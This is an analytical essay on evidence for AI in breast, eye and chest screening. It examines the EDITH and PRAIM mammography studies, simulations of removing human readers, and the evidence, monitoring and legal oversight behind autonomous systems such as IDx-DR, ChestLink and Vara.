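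- **Software for triage:** the software goes first. One person reads the mammograms it rates as low-likelihood and two people read the high-likelihood ones, knowing the rating. Those with a very high score always go to arbitration.

Another person or a panel arbitrates disagreements. According to the registry entry, at least one person will look at every image and at least two will make final decisions about cancer detection. The second commitment presumably covers recalls, since one person and the software can agree that a mammogram is normal without anyone else seeing it.

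Each centre that joins starts with a short set-up phase in which two people still read every mammogram and may also consider the software's result. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says this lets staff check the system and get used to its output. The phase may also affect T, because readers who have seen the software's mistakes could trust it differently from readers who have not.

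The trial's two main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers regard detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, a figure they took from MASAI. For recall, they set a strict noninferiority margin of two extra recalls per 1,000. British services recall about 40 women per 1,000, so the margin allows an increase of only 5%. A workflow that led to two extra recalls and found one extra cancer per 1,000 would add only one needless recall for each extra cancer.

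The detection test is probably against no difference, with one extra cancer per 1,000 women as the smallest gain that the trial is meant to detect. However, the registry entry gives the null hypothesis, the claim that the data must disprove, as a difference of less than one per 1,000. Read literally, with 220,000 women in each arm and about eight cancers per 1,000, this would require an observed gain of at least 1.5 per 1,000, and a workflow with a true gain of exactly one would almost always fail.

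Some women have implants or non-standard images that the software can't read. They will have ordinary double reading but still count in their assigned arm. Counting them this way fairly estimates what a service would gain from adopting the workflow, but slightly understates the effect on women whose mammograms the software can read.

EDITH could eventually give much more precise evidence on interval cancers than MASAI. Kelly and colleagues matched their NHS sample to nationally reported rates, which gave about 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women between screens. At that rate, each EDITH arm would have around 640, enough to measure the ratio between two arms to within about 12%, compared with about 34% in MASAI. But interval cancers are a secondary outcome, and the main analysis will come before the researchers have counted them. The NHS will therefore have detection rates, which overdiagnosis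 can inflate, well before it has the interval cancer rates that could correct them. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Gilbert, has named overdiagnosis as one of the harms to avoid, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026).

The trial is also running late. The government announced it in February 2025, and its registry entry listed a planned enrolment period of May 2026 to November 2028. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026) reports the University of Cambridge's announcement on 23 November 2026 that the trial had started in Cambridgeshire, the first area to take part. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that recruitment was under way. Even if enrolment ends on schedule, three years of follow-up for the last women would run to late 2031.

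### Removing the second reader and removing the last one

If these trials succeed, they will support replacing one of two readers. The remaining reader may still catch a cancer that the software misses, and if the two disagree, another person arbitrates. If software replaces both readers, a woman whose cancer it misses gets a normal result, and the cancer is found through symptoms or at her next screening appointment, which in Britain is three years later.

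In ScreenTrustCAD, the software flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged. Replacing the second radiologist with the software would have lost eight of the cancers found by double reading, for a net gain of 11. Replacing both radiologists would have lost 23, for a net loss of four. The software adds the same 19 cancers in both cases, so the difference of 15 comes from removing the remaining radiologist.

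A net loss of four detected cancers in 250 is small, and some programmes might accept it to save so much work. But the figure depends on radiologists still reviewing every flagged case in the consensus discussion, and it does not show which cancers would have been dangerous.

Losses can also compound across successive noninferiority trials. Suppose a programme replaces its second reader after a trial with a 20% margin for interval cancers, then tests removing the last reader against the new workflow with the same margin. Both changes could pass even if the final arrangement produced up to 44% more interval cancers than double reading, because 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.44. A trial of full removal should therefore use the original double reading as its comparator.

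MASAI gives a more direct indication of what the last reader contributes. Single radiologists read tens of thousands of mammograms that the software had scored as lower-risk. Any cancers they found would have been missed if the software had cleared those mammograms alone. That count would still be an imperfect measure of their contribution, because the radiologists worked with the software's help and may have searched less carefully when it had found little that was suspicious.

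## Using records of assisted reading to simulate removal: the PRAIM study

In PRAIM, a large German study, radiologists read every mammogram, including the 262,055 that the software had labelled normal. The research team reported how many cancers the radiologists found in that group, then used the same records to simulate a programme in which nobody reads the mammograms labelled normal.

### A tag, an alert and a choice of viewer

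*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection...* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either radiologist found it suspicious, both met with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman.

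The 119 radiologists could report each examination in their usual viewing software or in a viewer made by Vara. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers reported it in Vara's viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. In 59% of the AI group, only one reader used Vara's viewer.

That viewer helps in two ways. It tags the least suspicious examinations (56.7% of all examinations in the study) as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, and it provides a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist calls one of these unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the suggestion. The radiologist therefore judges the images before seeing an alert, but sees the normal tag before opening the examination.

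The design comes from *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that software decide the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to a radiologist. In PRAIM, however, radiologists made every decision and could overrule both the tag and the alert.

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

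The safety net contributed to many of these detections. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations qualified for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 of them and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

These 204 cancers are an upper limit on the number that would have been missed without the alerts, although Eisemann and colleagues write that all of them would have been. According to the data description published with the paper, an examination counts as having an accepted alert if any of its readers accepted one. Where only one reader used Vara's viewer, the other may have flagged the same cancer unaided, in which case the woman would have gone to the consensus conference anyway.

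All 204 detections also required a radiologist to reconsider, so they belong to T. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts they saw. If most of the women flagged in those alerts were healthy, the radiologists prevented hundreds of needless recalls, but if many had cancer, the radiologists dismissed correct alerts. The published data cannot show which happened.

### Self-selection and the weighting that corrects for it

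Radiologists could see the tag before choosing a viewer, so some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because notes made in one viewer did not display properly in another, which was awkward in consensus conferences, and because for part of the study Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once.

This habit moved cancers into the control group. Radiologists used Vara's viewer for 59% of the tagged examinations and 53% of the others, which included nearly all the cancers. In an illustration by Eisemann and colleagues, a gap of about this size in viewer use (66.8% against 61.7%) creates a false difference of 13.6% in detection rates, even if radiologists are equally good with both viewers. The team had not expected the problem and had to change its analysis plan.

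The new plan used overlap weighting. For each examination, the analysts estimated a propensity score, *e*, the probability that a reader would use Vara's viewer, given who the readers were and whether the examination had a normal tag. They then weighted each AI-group examination by 1 − *e* and each control examination by *e*. If a pair of radiologists used the viewer for 80 of 100 tagged examinations, those 80 would have a weight of 0.2 each and the other 20 a weight of 0.8 each, so both groups would have a total weight of 16. A pair that split the 100 examinations evenly would have a total weight of 25 in each group, while a pair that used the viewer for 99 would have only about 1. The adjusted results therefore mainly describe radiologists who regularly used both viewers.

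The weighting changes the results considerably. The table rows that adjust only for the tag are calculated from the paper's counts and show what the rates would be if both groups had the same share of tagged examinations.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers, adjusted for the tag only | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
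| Cancers, published weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted for the tag only | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls, published weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The recall result depends almost entirely on the adjustment for who read the mammograms. Before any adjustment, radiologists recalled more women in the AI group, and adjusting for the tag widens the gap. The gap disappears only when the analysis compares examinations read by the same radiologists, probably because radiologists who recall many women also used Vara's viewer more often. If so, the adjustment is right, but the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls still depends on it, whereas MASAI controlled for such differences through random assignment.

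Some selection may remain, because the weighting only distinguishes tagged from untagged examinations. Among untagged examinations, 3.7% of the AI group and 3.3% of the control group scored high enough for an alert. This difference would favour the AI group unless the adjustment for readers removes it. The AI group also had fewer high-grade cancers, even after weighting (0.6 against 0.8 per 1,000). That could be due to chance, or to radiologists choosing their usual software for the most obvious cancers, which would make AI look worse.

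Eisemann and colleagues tested for remaining bias with a placebo analysis, in which a made-up intervention should have no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They concluded that no bias remained, but the interval is also consistent with a bias more than half as large as the reported gain. Vara also paid for the study, employed three of the researchers, and helped to design the study, interpret the data and write the report.

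### What readers found in the tagged mammograms

The software computed the tag for every woman, including those whose radiologists never opened Vara's viewer. The tables therefore report the outcome of human reading on tagged mammograms in both groups. The last three rows below are calculated from the published counts and are not adjusted for selection.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group | Both |
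|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 | 262,055 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 | 5,454 | 13,486 |
| Recalls | 1,905 | 1,162 | 3,067 |
| Biopsies | 82 | 86 | 168 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Recalls per cancer found | 95 | 46 | 68 |

For the AI group, these counts come close to directly measuring the oversight value on the mammograms that the software would clear. If the tag had been final, 20 women with cancer would have received a normal result. In one example from the paper, both radiologists flagged a 9 mm invasive cancer in a tagged examination, against the software's advice.

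The same radiologists recalled 1,885 women with tagged mammograms who did not have cancer, or 94 for each cancer found. Using the exchange rate *w* from the invented example of two systems, a programme should keep radiologists reading these mammograms only if it considers one missed cancer worse than 94 needless recalls. Across the whole AI group, there were about seven recalls per cancer.

Radiologists using Vara's viewer also spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged examination. If both readers take that long, finding each cancer among the tagged mammograms requires about 170 hours of reading and some 400 consensus conferences.

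### Did the tag make readers less careful?

Readers in the AI group found cancers in tagged mammograms at just over half the rate of readers in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. By a simple calculation, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.31 to 1.00, so chance is a possible but weak explanation for the difference.

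The tag may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, and the viewer has a list that presents tagged examinations one after another for faster reading. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce false recalls through automation bias, but the same bias could cause radiologists to dismiss cancers. However, clearly normal mammograms should take less time to read even without a tag, and the study could not measure reading times in the control group.

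The recall figures fit this explanation only loosely. Careless readers should recall fewer women, but the AI group's recall rate on tagged mammograms was 13% higher than the control group's. On untagged mammograms, it was 31% higher. The tag may therefore have led these radiologists to recall fewer women than they otherwise would have, although some of the difference comes from recalls that the safety net added on untagged mammograms.

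The same pattern could arise if radiologists read every examination with equal care but reported suspicious ones in a different viewer. An examination's group depended on the viewer in which the radiologists submitted their reports. A radiologist who opened a tagged examination in Vara's viewer, saw a mass and wanted to make notes for the consensus conference had a reason to report it in the usual software instead. If the other reader did not use Vara's viewer either, the cancer would count for the control group. The paper doesn't report that this happened with tagged examinations, but the motives it describes apply to any suspicious case.

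The groups may also have differed in which AI models tagged their mammograms, because Vara updated its models three times during the study. If radiologists used the viewer more as the models improved, the AI group's tags would have been more reliable, leaving fewer cancers among its tagged mammograms. The groups also differed in their sites and radiologists, and the published rates for tagged mammograms do not adjust for either.

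The evidence does not settle the question, but sorting cannot affect the combined figure, because an examination moved from one viewer to the other still counts in the total. Across both viewers, radiologists found 45 cancers among the tagged mammograms, or 1.6% of all cancers in the study. This figure mixes readers who saw the tag with readers who did not, but it is the safest single estimate of what people contributed. It is also consistent with the test of Vara's software on a million Norwegian examinations, where unaided readers had found about 0.15 cancers per 1,000 among the 70% with the lowest scores.

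The cause still matters when choosing an arrangement. If the tag made readers less attentive, a programme could find some of the missed cancers by hiding the tag, and the value of a reader would be closer to 0.23 cancers found per 1,000 than to 0.13. Even then, there would be about 45 needless recalls for each cancer found.

### Leaving the tagged mammograms unread

To simulate removal, Eisemann and colleagues took the AI group's records and changed the outcome of every tagged examination to "normal", deleting any recall or cancer detection that followed from it. They left the control group unchanged and applied the same weighting.

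| Per 1,000 women | Two unaided readers | Readers with AI | Readers with AI, tagged mammograms unread (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, relative to unaided reading | – | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Consensus conferences | 111.1 | 112.7 | 89.5 |
| Recalls | 38.3 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| Biopsies | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 |

The simulated programme found 16.7% more cancers than unaided double reading and recalled 15.0% fewer women, with 56.7% fewer examinations to read. Based on average reading times in Vara's viewer, the saving in time would be smaller, about 43%, because tagged examinations are quicker to read (39 seconds, compared with 67 for the others).

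Vara calls this result "a practical path forward" in *PRAIM*, an article on its website, and stresses that detection improved even without a radiologist looking at the tagged mammograms. Detection did improve over unaided reading, but that comparison combines two changes. Radiologists gained the software's help on the untagged mammograms, which raised detection, and they stopped reading the tagged ones, which lowered it. A programme could give radiologists the software's help and still have them read every mammogram.

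The effect of removal is the difference between the last two columns. Detection falls from 17.6% to 16.7% above the control group, a loss of about five cancers per 100,000 women screened, and recalls fall by about 480. This comparison supports removal better than the 16.7% alone, because the loss in detection is small and the reduction in recalls is large.

Alexander Katalinic, the epidemiologist who led the study, drew a narrower conclusion than the company. According to Inside Precision Medicine, he said the simulations suggest that AI could replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for mammograms tagged as normal. The simulation removed both readers from those mammograms, as does the use for which Vara later obtained its certificate.

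### What the simulation assumes

Like the simulation on a million Norwegian examinations, this one assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as before, even though cancer is more common among them (about 14 detected per 1,000 instead of 6). If radiologists recalled women more readily as a result, or used the extra time to read more carefully, they could detect more cancers than the simulation estimates. More recalls would also reduce the benefit of removal, and a 20% rise on the untagged mammograms would cancel the entire reduction in recalls. Radiologists using Vara's viewer have probably made some of these adjustments already, because they could see which examinations had no tag.

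A small change in how well radiologists read the remaining mammograms could outweigh the loss that the simulation counts. The AI group had 1,659 cancers in untagged mammograms and 20 in tagged ones. If removing the tagged mammograms made radiologists 1.2% better at finding cancers in the rest, there would be no net loss of detections, and if it made them 1.2% worse, the loss would double. PRAIM can't measure an effect that small, and nobody in the study worked under the simulated arrangement.

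The simulation also assumes that the operating point stays the same, which favours removal. PRAIM gives some support for that assumption. Vara had set its thresholds on older German data to tag about 60% of examinations and trigger alerts on 1.5%, and across 12 sites and five makes of mammography machine the actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. But a steady average can hide a site where tagging is inaccurate, and thresholds set on old images did not hold in the live London test by Kelly and colleagues. Vara accepts that even the best model's performance can shift outside a study.

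A shift would also be harder to notice if nobody read the tagged mammograms. The PRAIM data description lists disagreements between radiologists and the software among the signals that Vara monitors. A rise in the number of tagged mammograms that radiologists flag is an early warning that the tag has become unreliable.

Another assumption is that removal would lose only the 20 cancers found with the tag in view. This is correct for a programme that already shows its radiologists the tag and plans to continue. For a programme that could hide the tag, the assumption understates the loss from removal if the tag made readers less careful, because the loss would then be nearer 36 cancers than 20.

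Finally, the records contain only cancers found through screening. A tagged mammogram with a cancer that both radiologists missed counts as a correct normal result, with or without readers. This doesn't bias the count of cancers lost by removing the readers, because they had already missed those cancers. But it makes cancer look rarer in the tagged mammograms than it is, and it hides what a more careful reader might have found. Among the low-scoring Norwegian examinations, interval cancers outnumbered the cancers that readers had found by about six to one, though not all of the interval cancers would have been visible.

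In one respect, the lack of follow-up may make removal look more harmful than it would be, because the simulation treats all 20 deleted cancers as equally serious losses. Some might have been harmless, and others might have been just as treatable at the next screen two years later. The paper doesn't give the type or stage of these 20, so the harm from missing them is unknown.

### The missing interval cancers

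Eisemann and colleagues planned to study interval cancers after two to three years, but their published data set has no column for them. The minimum follow-up in the 2025 paper was 200 days, which was long enough to complete the records of cancers found at screening but too short to find the ones that everyone missed. The last women in the study were due for their next screen in February 2025. The University of Lübeck lists the project as finished in April 2025, with the 2025 paper as its only publication, and the team does not appear to have published interval cancer results since. Gommers and colleagues reported such results for MASAI in January 2026.

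Follow-up would show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts marked real cancers, and whether the higher detection rate led to fewer interval cancers. It would help less in deciding whether the tag made readers careless. If it did, about 16 cancers that the AI group's readers missed in tagged mammograms should have been found later or at the next screen. At the Norwegian rate, around 140 interval cancers would follow those mammograms anyway, so an extra 16 would be hard to tell from chance variation.

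## Systems authorised to report without a reviewer

PRAIM only simulated leaving mammograms unread, but European screening programmes may now do it with real patients. Vara's certificate of September 2026 followed authorisations of other software that reports without a reviewer, including one product for diabetic eye disease and one for chest X-rays. The evidence behind these three products varies widely.

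| | IDx-DR | ChestLink | Vara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | FDA, 2018 | European certificate, 2022 | European certificate, 2026 |
| What the software decides alone | Whether a patient needs an eye specialist | That a chest X-ray is normal | That a screening mammogram is normal |
| Who would otherwise read the images | Often nobody | A radiologist | Usually two radiologists |
| Main public evidence | Prospective trial of the software alone | Tests on old X-rays, supervised pilots | Study in which radiologists read every mammogram |

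### IDx-DR: a trial of the software alone

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that is the main cause of blindness among Americans of working age. A clinic assistant photographs both eyes, and the software reports that the patient has disease that needs a specialist, that the patient has no disease that does, or that the images are too poor to grade. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the software to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to one model of camera.

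*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care practices to test the system. The practices' own staff, who had never photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training. An outside company locked the software with its threshold already set, and kept the manufacturer from seeing the results until the trial was over.

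Every patient then had a second, more thorough set of images, whatever the software had reported. A specialist reading centre graded these without seeing the software's output. The trial therefore avoided the verification bias that affects standalone tests of mammography software.

The software flagged 173 of 198 patients with disease (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (a specificity of 89.5%). The targets agreed with the FDA beforehand were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The formal statistical test was less strict, requiring only that the results rule out values below 75% and 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to about 82%, which is below the 85% target. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, photographs taken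 by novices and less selected patients. A hospital that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss about 3% of patients with disease, but it missed about 13% in the trial.

The software could not grade the images of another 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. According to the label, clinics should retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. If all 33 count as referrals, sensitivity is 88% and specificity is 86%. These are probably the best estimates of how the whole arrangement would perform.

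The trial measured A but not H or T, so it cannot provide an oversight value. That gap matters little for the permitted use. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, and a primary care practice usually has no eye specialist whose reading the software would replace. The FDA also reasoned that errors would do limited harm. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test can catch a missed case, and a false alarm leads to an examination that the patient was already due to have. An eye hospital that wanted to dismiss its graders could not rely on either the trial or this reasoning, because it would lose expert readings that the primary care practices never had.

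A specialist who examines the eye can also notice other diseases, and the software's accuracy score does not count those findings. In 11 patients the reading centre found an enlarged cup (the hollow at the centre of the optic disc), a possible sign of glaucoma. The software, IDx-DR, did not flag six of these patients. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, and its label warns that it does not screen for the disease.

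### IDx-DR in later use

The main problem in later use has been images that the software can't grade. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital and got a result for only 63.4%, compared with 96.1% in the American trial. The German staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils, which almost a quarter of the American patients had needed, and they could not retake a photograph after submitting it. Some of the German patients had known eye disease, and some were photographed with a different camera, so much of this use fell outside what the FDA had authorised.

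Results were missing more often for patients with severe disease. Staff could not obtain a full set of images from 10.5% of all patients, compared with 37% of those with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Leaving out patients without a full set would make the software look more accurate while ignoring many of the people who most need a diagnosis. One medical student's images also improved with practice, from being ungradable in 46.9% of patients on the first day to none on the fourth.

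The software's normal results seem reliable. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* describes its use in Lausanne, where two retinal specialists reviewed the images of all 795 patients with a normal result and agreed with the software every time. With no disagreements in 795 patients, the true rate is probably below 0.5%. However, the specialists saw only the same photographs, so they could not have found disease outside the frame.

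The software's tendency to over-refer may explain part of this. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports that IDx-DR flagged 141 of the 142 patients who needed referral, but also 191 of the 616 who did not. Its specificity was 69%, far below that in the American trial, and a clinic would need specialists to see all those patients.

The benefit of an autonomous test also depends on what patients do next. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomised trial, 64% of the young people with a positive AI result (16 of 25) saw a specialist within six months, compared with 22% of the control group, who received only an ordinary referral. The groups differ because the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, but giving people that news immediately is much of the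 purpose of the test. American clinics have still been slow to adopt AI screening. Ophthalmology Times describes a cohort study in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had any retinal imaging, and very few of those had AI screening.

Software tested alone is easier to retest when the manufacturer updates it. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the FDA cleared a new version in 2022 after the manufacturer ran it on images from the original trial. A study of assisted reading cannot be reused this way, because old records cannot show how readers would respond to new output. Other companies have also relied on tests of the software alone. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of a competing product in more than 1,200 patients.

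### ChestLink and the definition of normal

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it is highly confident they are normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* announced the product's certificate and cited more than a year of supervised pilots covering over 500,000 X-rays. The chief executive said a sensitivity of 99% had "translated to zero clinically relevant errors" at the pilot hospitals.

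That claim depends on what counts as "relevant". If only a fifth of the X-rays were abnormal, a sensitivity of 99% would mean the software passed about 1,000 abnormal ones as normal. Either somebody judged them all unimportant or nobody noticed them. Radiologists checked the software's preliminary reports during the pilots, so how often they changed one would have been a direct measure of the value of oversight, but the announcement does not give that figure.

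*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022), a study from Oulu, Finland, tested ChestLink on 9,579 old X-rays from primary care. One of the researchers worked for Oxipit. The software cleared 1,701 X-rays, and the researchers counted nine of these as misses, giving a sensitivity of 99.8%. The nine showed slightly enlarged hearts, faint shadowing in the lungs and a little fluid around one lung.

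The original radiologists had reported something abnormal in 156 of the cleared X-rays. Two radiologists from the research team reviewed these and judged 147 of the findings to be insignificant or mistaken. Measured against the original reports, the software's sensitivity would have been about 97%. Many of the 147 were findings such as healed rib fractures, which rarely change a patient's treatment, so the reclassification is often reasonable. But it could only reduce the number of misses. Where the software and the original radiologist had both classified an X-ray as normal, the team checked only the written report, not the image, so it could not find abnormalities that both had missed. The team also counted findings visible only in the side view as insignificant because the software analysed only the front view, although a radiologist working without the software would have seen both views.

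*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, an outside evaluation in Denmark by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, compared ChestLink with the hospitals' own radiology reports. It used a stronger reference standard, labels from three chest radiologists, according to HealthDay's *AI Has High Sensitivity for Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2023). The software flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), while the reports had identified 72.3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. One of the ten abnormal X-rays it missed had a critical finding, a subtle sign of pneumonia.

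The software and the radiologists were doing different jobs, so the 27-point gap in sensitivity isn't a fair comparison. ChestLink cleared only 7.8% of X-rays and passed the other 92% to people, and a program that flags nearly everything will have a high sensitivity. Whether radiologists can be removed depends on how many of the ten missed X-rays a radiologist would have caught, which can't be calculated from the two averages. A study in which radiologists still review the X-rays that the software clears would measure this, and RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that the Danish team suggested a larger prospective study of this kind.

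Another Oxipit product shows why a "normal" result from an assistive tool can't simply be treated as final. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, the company's ChestEye found no heart or lung abnormality in 1,089 X-rays and was wrong about 93 of them, or 8.5%. ChestLink was wrong about 0.5% of the X-rays it cleared in Oulu. The comparison is rough because the patients and reference standards differed, but Oxipit tuned ChestLink to clear an X-ray only when an abnormality is very unlikely.

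In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, Oxipit also recommends introducing ChestLink in stages. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then has staff check its preliminary reports, and only then lets it report alone. If the hospital records every correction during the second stage, it could learn what its own radiologists contribute.

### What Vara's certificate permits

Vara's certificate under the EU Medical Device Regulation covers only organised population screening, not women with symptoms. Vara (2026) says its software may report clearly normal examinations on its own, while "at least one radiologist" must read each of the others. Whether a programme may use it this way still depends on national guidelines.

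Vara calls PRAIM an important evidence base for the certificate. The Next Web correctly objects that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading. However, PRAIM's count of the cancers that radiologists found in mammograms tagged as normal is still relevant evidence about clearing such mammograms.

PRAIM's simulation kept two readers for the untagged mammograms, but the certificate requires only "at least one", so a programme could comply with it while having a single radiologist read them. Nearly all of the cancers are in that group, and the simulation did not estimate how many one reader would miss. Vara also has an earlier certificate for use as an independent second reader, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*, so the software might serve as the second reader for these mammograms. PRAIM did not test that combination either.

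Vara says no study could settle the matter. Its chief executive, Jonas Muff, argues that performance can drift when software is used with new machines, at new sites or for a new age group, so its current performance matters rather than its past trial results. The company therefore built a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets each site's operating point and tracks equipment changes, system health, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recalls. If the signals move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full human reading. Neither the press release nor Muff's article states those limits.

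### What monitoring can still detect

Muff is right about drift. The thresholds for Google's software failed within two weeks in London, and a monitoring system would have caught that. But Vara gathered its seven years of monitoring data while radiologists were reading every mammogram. Once radiologists stop reading the mammograms that the software clears, some of the signals used for monitoring will no longer be available.

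| Signal | When it arrives | What it can show if nobody reads the cleared mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms cleared | Within days | A shift in many women's scores, for example after a change of machine |
| Recalls and cancers among the mammograms people read | Within weeks | A large loss of cancers |
| Software scores of the cancers people find | Within weeks | Cancers moving closer to the clearing threshold |
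| Radiologists disagreeing with a "normal" result | – | Nothing, because the signal is gone |
| Interval cancers | Up to two years or more | Cancers among the cleared women, after the delay has happened |

The early signals are good at detecting broad shifts but poor at detecting a small number of missed cancers. An average PRAIM site screened about 23,000 women a year and found about 140 cancers. If the software began to clear one in ten of those cancers, perhaps because a new machine made a certain type harder to recognise, the site would find 14 fewer a year. That drop would be hard to distinguish from chance, which alone makes the yearly number vary by about 12 in either direction. The share of mammograms cleared would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

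Pooling data from many sites would help detect a fault that affects all of them, such as a bad software update. Vara reports more than 250,000 screenings a month, which would include over 1,500 cancers at PRAIM's rate. If a fault caused a tenth of those to be missed, the drop would be noticeable within weeks. A fault confined to one site or type of machine would still be hard to detect, and ATMON's rule works site by site.

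Radiologists could also read a random sample of the cleared mammograms, which would restore some of the lost signal. Neither of Vara's announcements mentions such a sample.

Returning a site to human reading requires available radiologists as well as a rule for when to switch. Muff compares autonomous triage to an autopilot, with ATMON alerting the radiologists when to take back control, but an aircraft's pilots are already in the cockpit, while radiologists may not be available. Vara presents autonomous triage as a remedy for a shortage of radiologists. If a site cut its radiologists' reading hours by the 43% that PRAIM estimated could be saved, a return to full reading would require 75% more hours at short notice. The announcements also do not specify whether anyone would review the mammograms that the software had cleared before the alarm.

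Continuous monitoring is a sensible addition to a study of autonomous reporting and would limit the damage from many kinds of failure. It does not replace such a study, because it cannot promptly show how many cancers radiologists would have found in the mammograms they no longer read.

### Legal requirements for human oversight

In the United States, the conditions depend on the type of device. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new device type, retinal diagnostic software, with its own rules. According to the summary on Innolitics, manufacturers must test accuracy under the expected conditions of use, measure how results vary with the operator and camera, and provide training. The IDx-DR label tells physicians to review the results and refer patients, but the rules do not require a clinician to interpret the images. The rules also require a plan for handling software changes,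 but not continuous monitoring of the software's accuracy in clinics.

Those rules apply only to retinal software. The FDA's rule for mammography CAD covers devices that are not meant to replace a radiologist's review, so Katz's plan for New York would need a product authorised on other terms.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated medical devices such as Vara's. Vara says that ATMON provides this oversight. But The Next Web reports that the EU has postponed the requirement for medical devices until 2 August 2028, so neither European certificate depended on it. It is also debatable whether ATMON would satisfy the requirement. Vara takes the Act to require a human "on the loop", supervising the system as a whole. Under ATMON, people can stop the software at a site, but nobody would be able to notice that an individual woman's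 normal result is wrong.

British radiation regulations require a human to sign off every report, which currently rules out autonomous reporting, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They add that liability for the software's mistakes is unsettled, since the instructions for most radiology AI place responsibility on the clinician using it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, and describes this arrangement as exceptional.

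### Radiologists for and against autonomous chest X-ray reading

Two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated autonomous chest X-ray reading at a conference in December 2025. Saurabh Jha, who argued for it, said that doctors now use most chest X-rays to follow a known illness or check the position of a tube, and seldom to make a diagnosis. In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey quotes Jha comparing autonomous reading to a white blood cell count, which no pathologist verifies by hand. Jha proposed that radiologists do quality control and leave individual X-rays to the software. According to Klenske, he also argued that some chest radiologists perform worse when they use AI.

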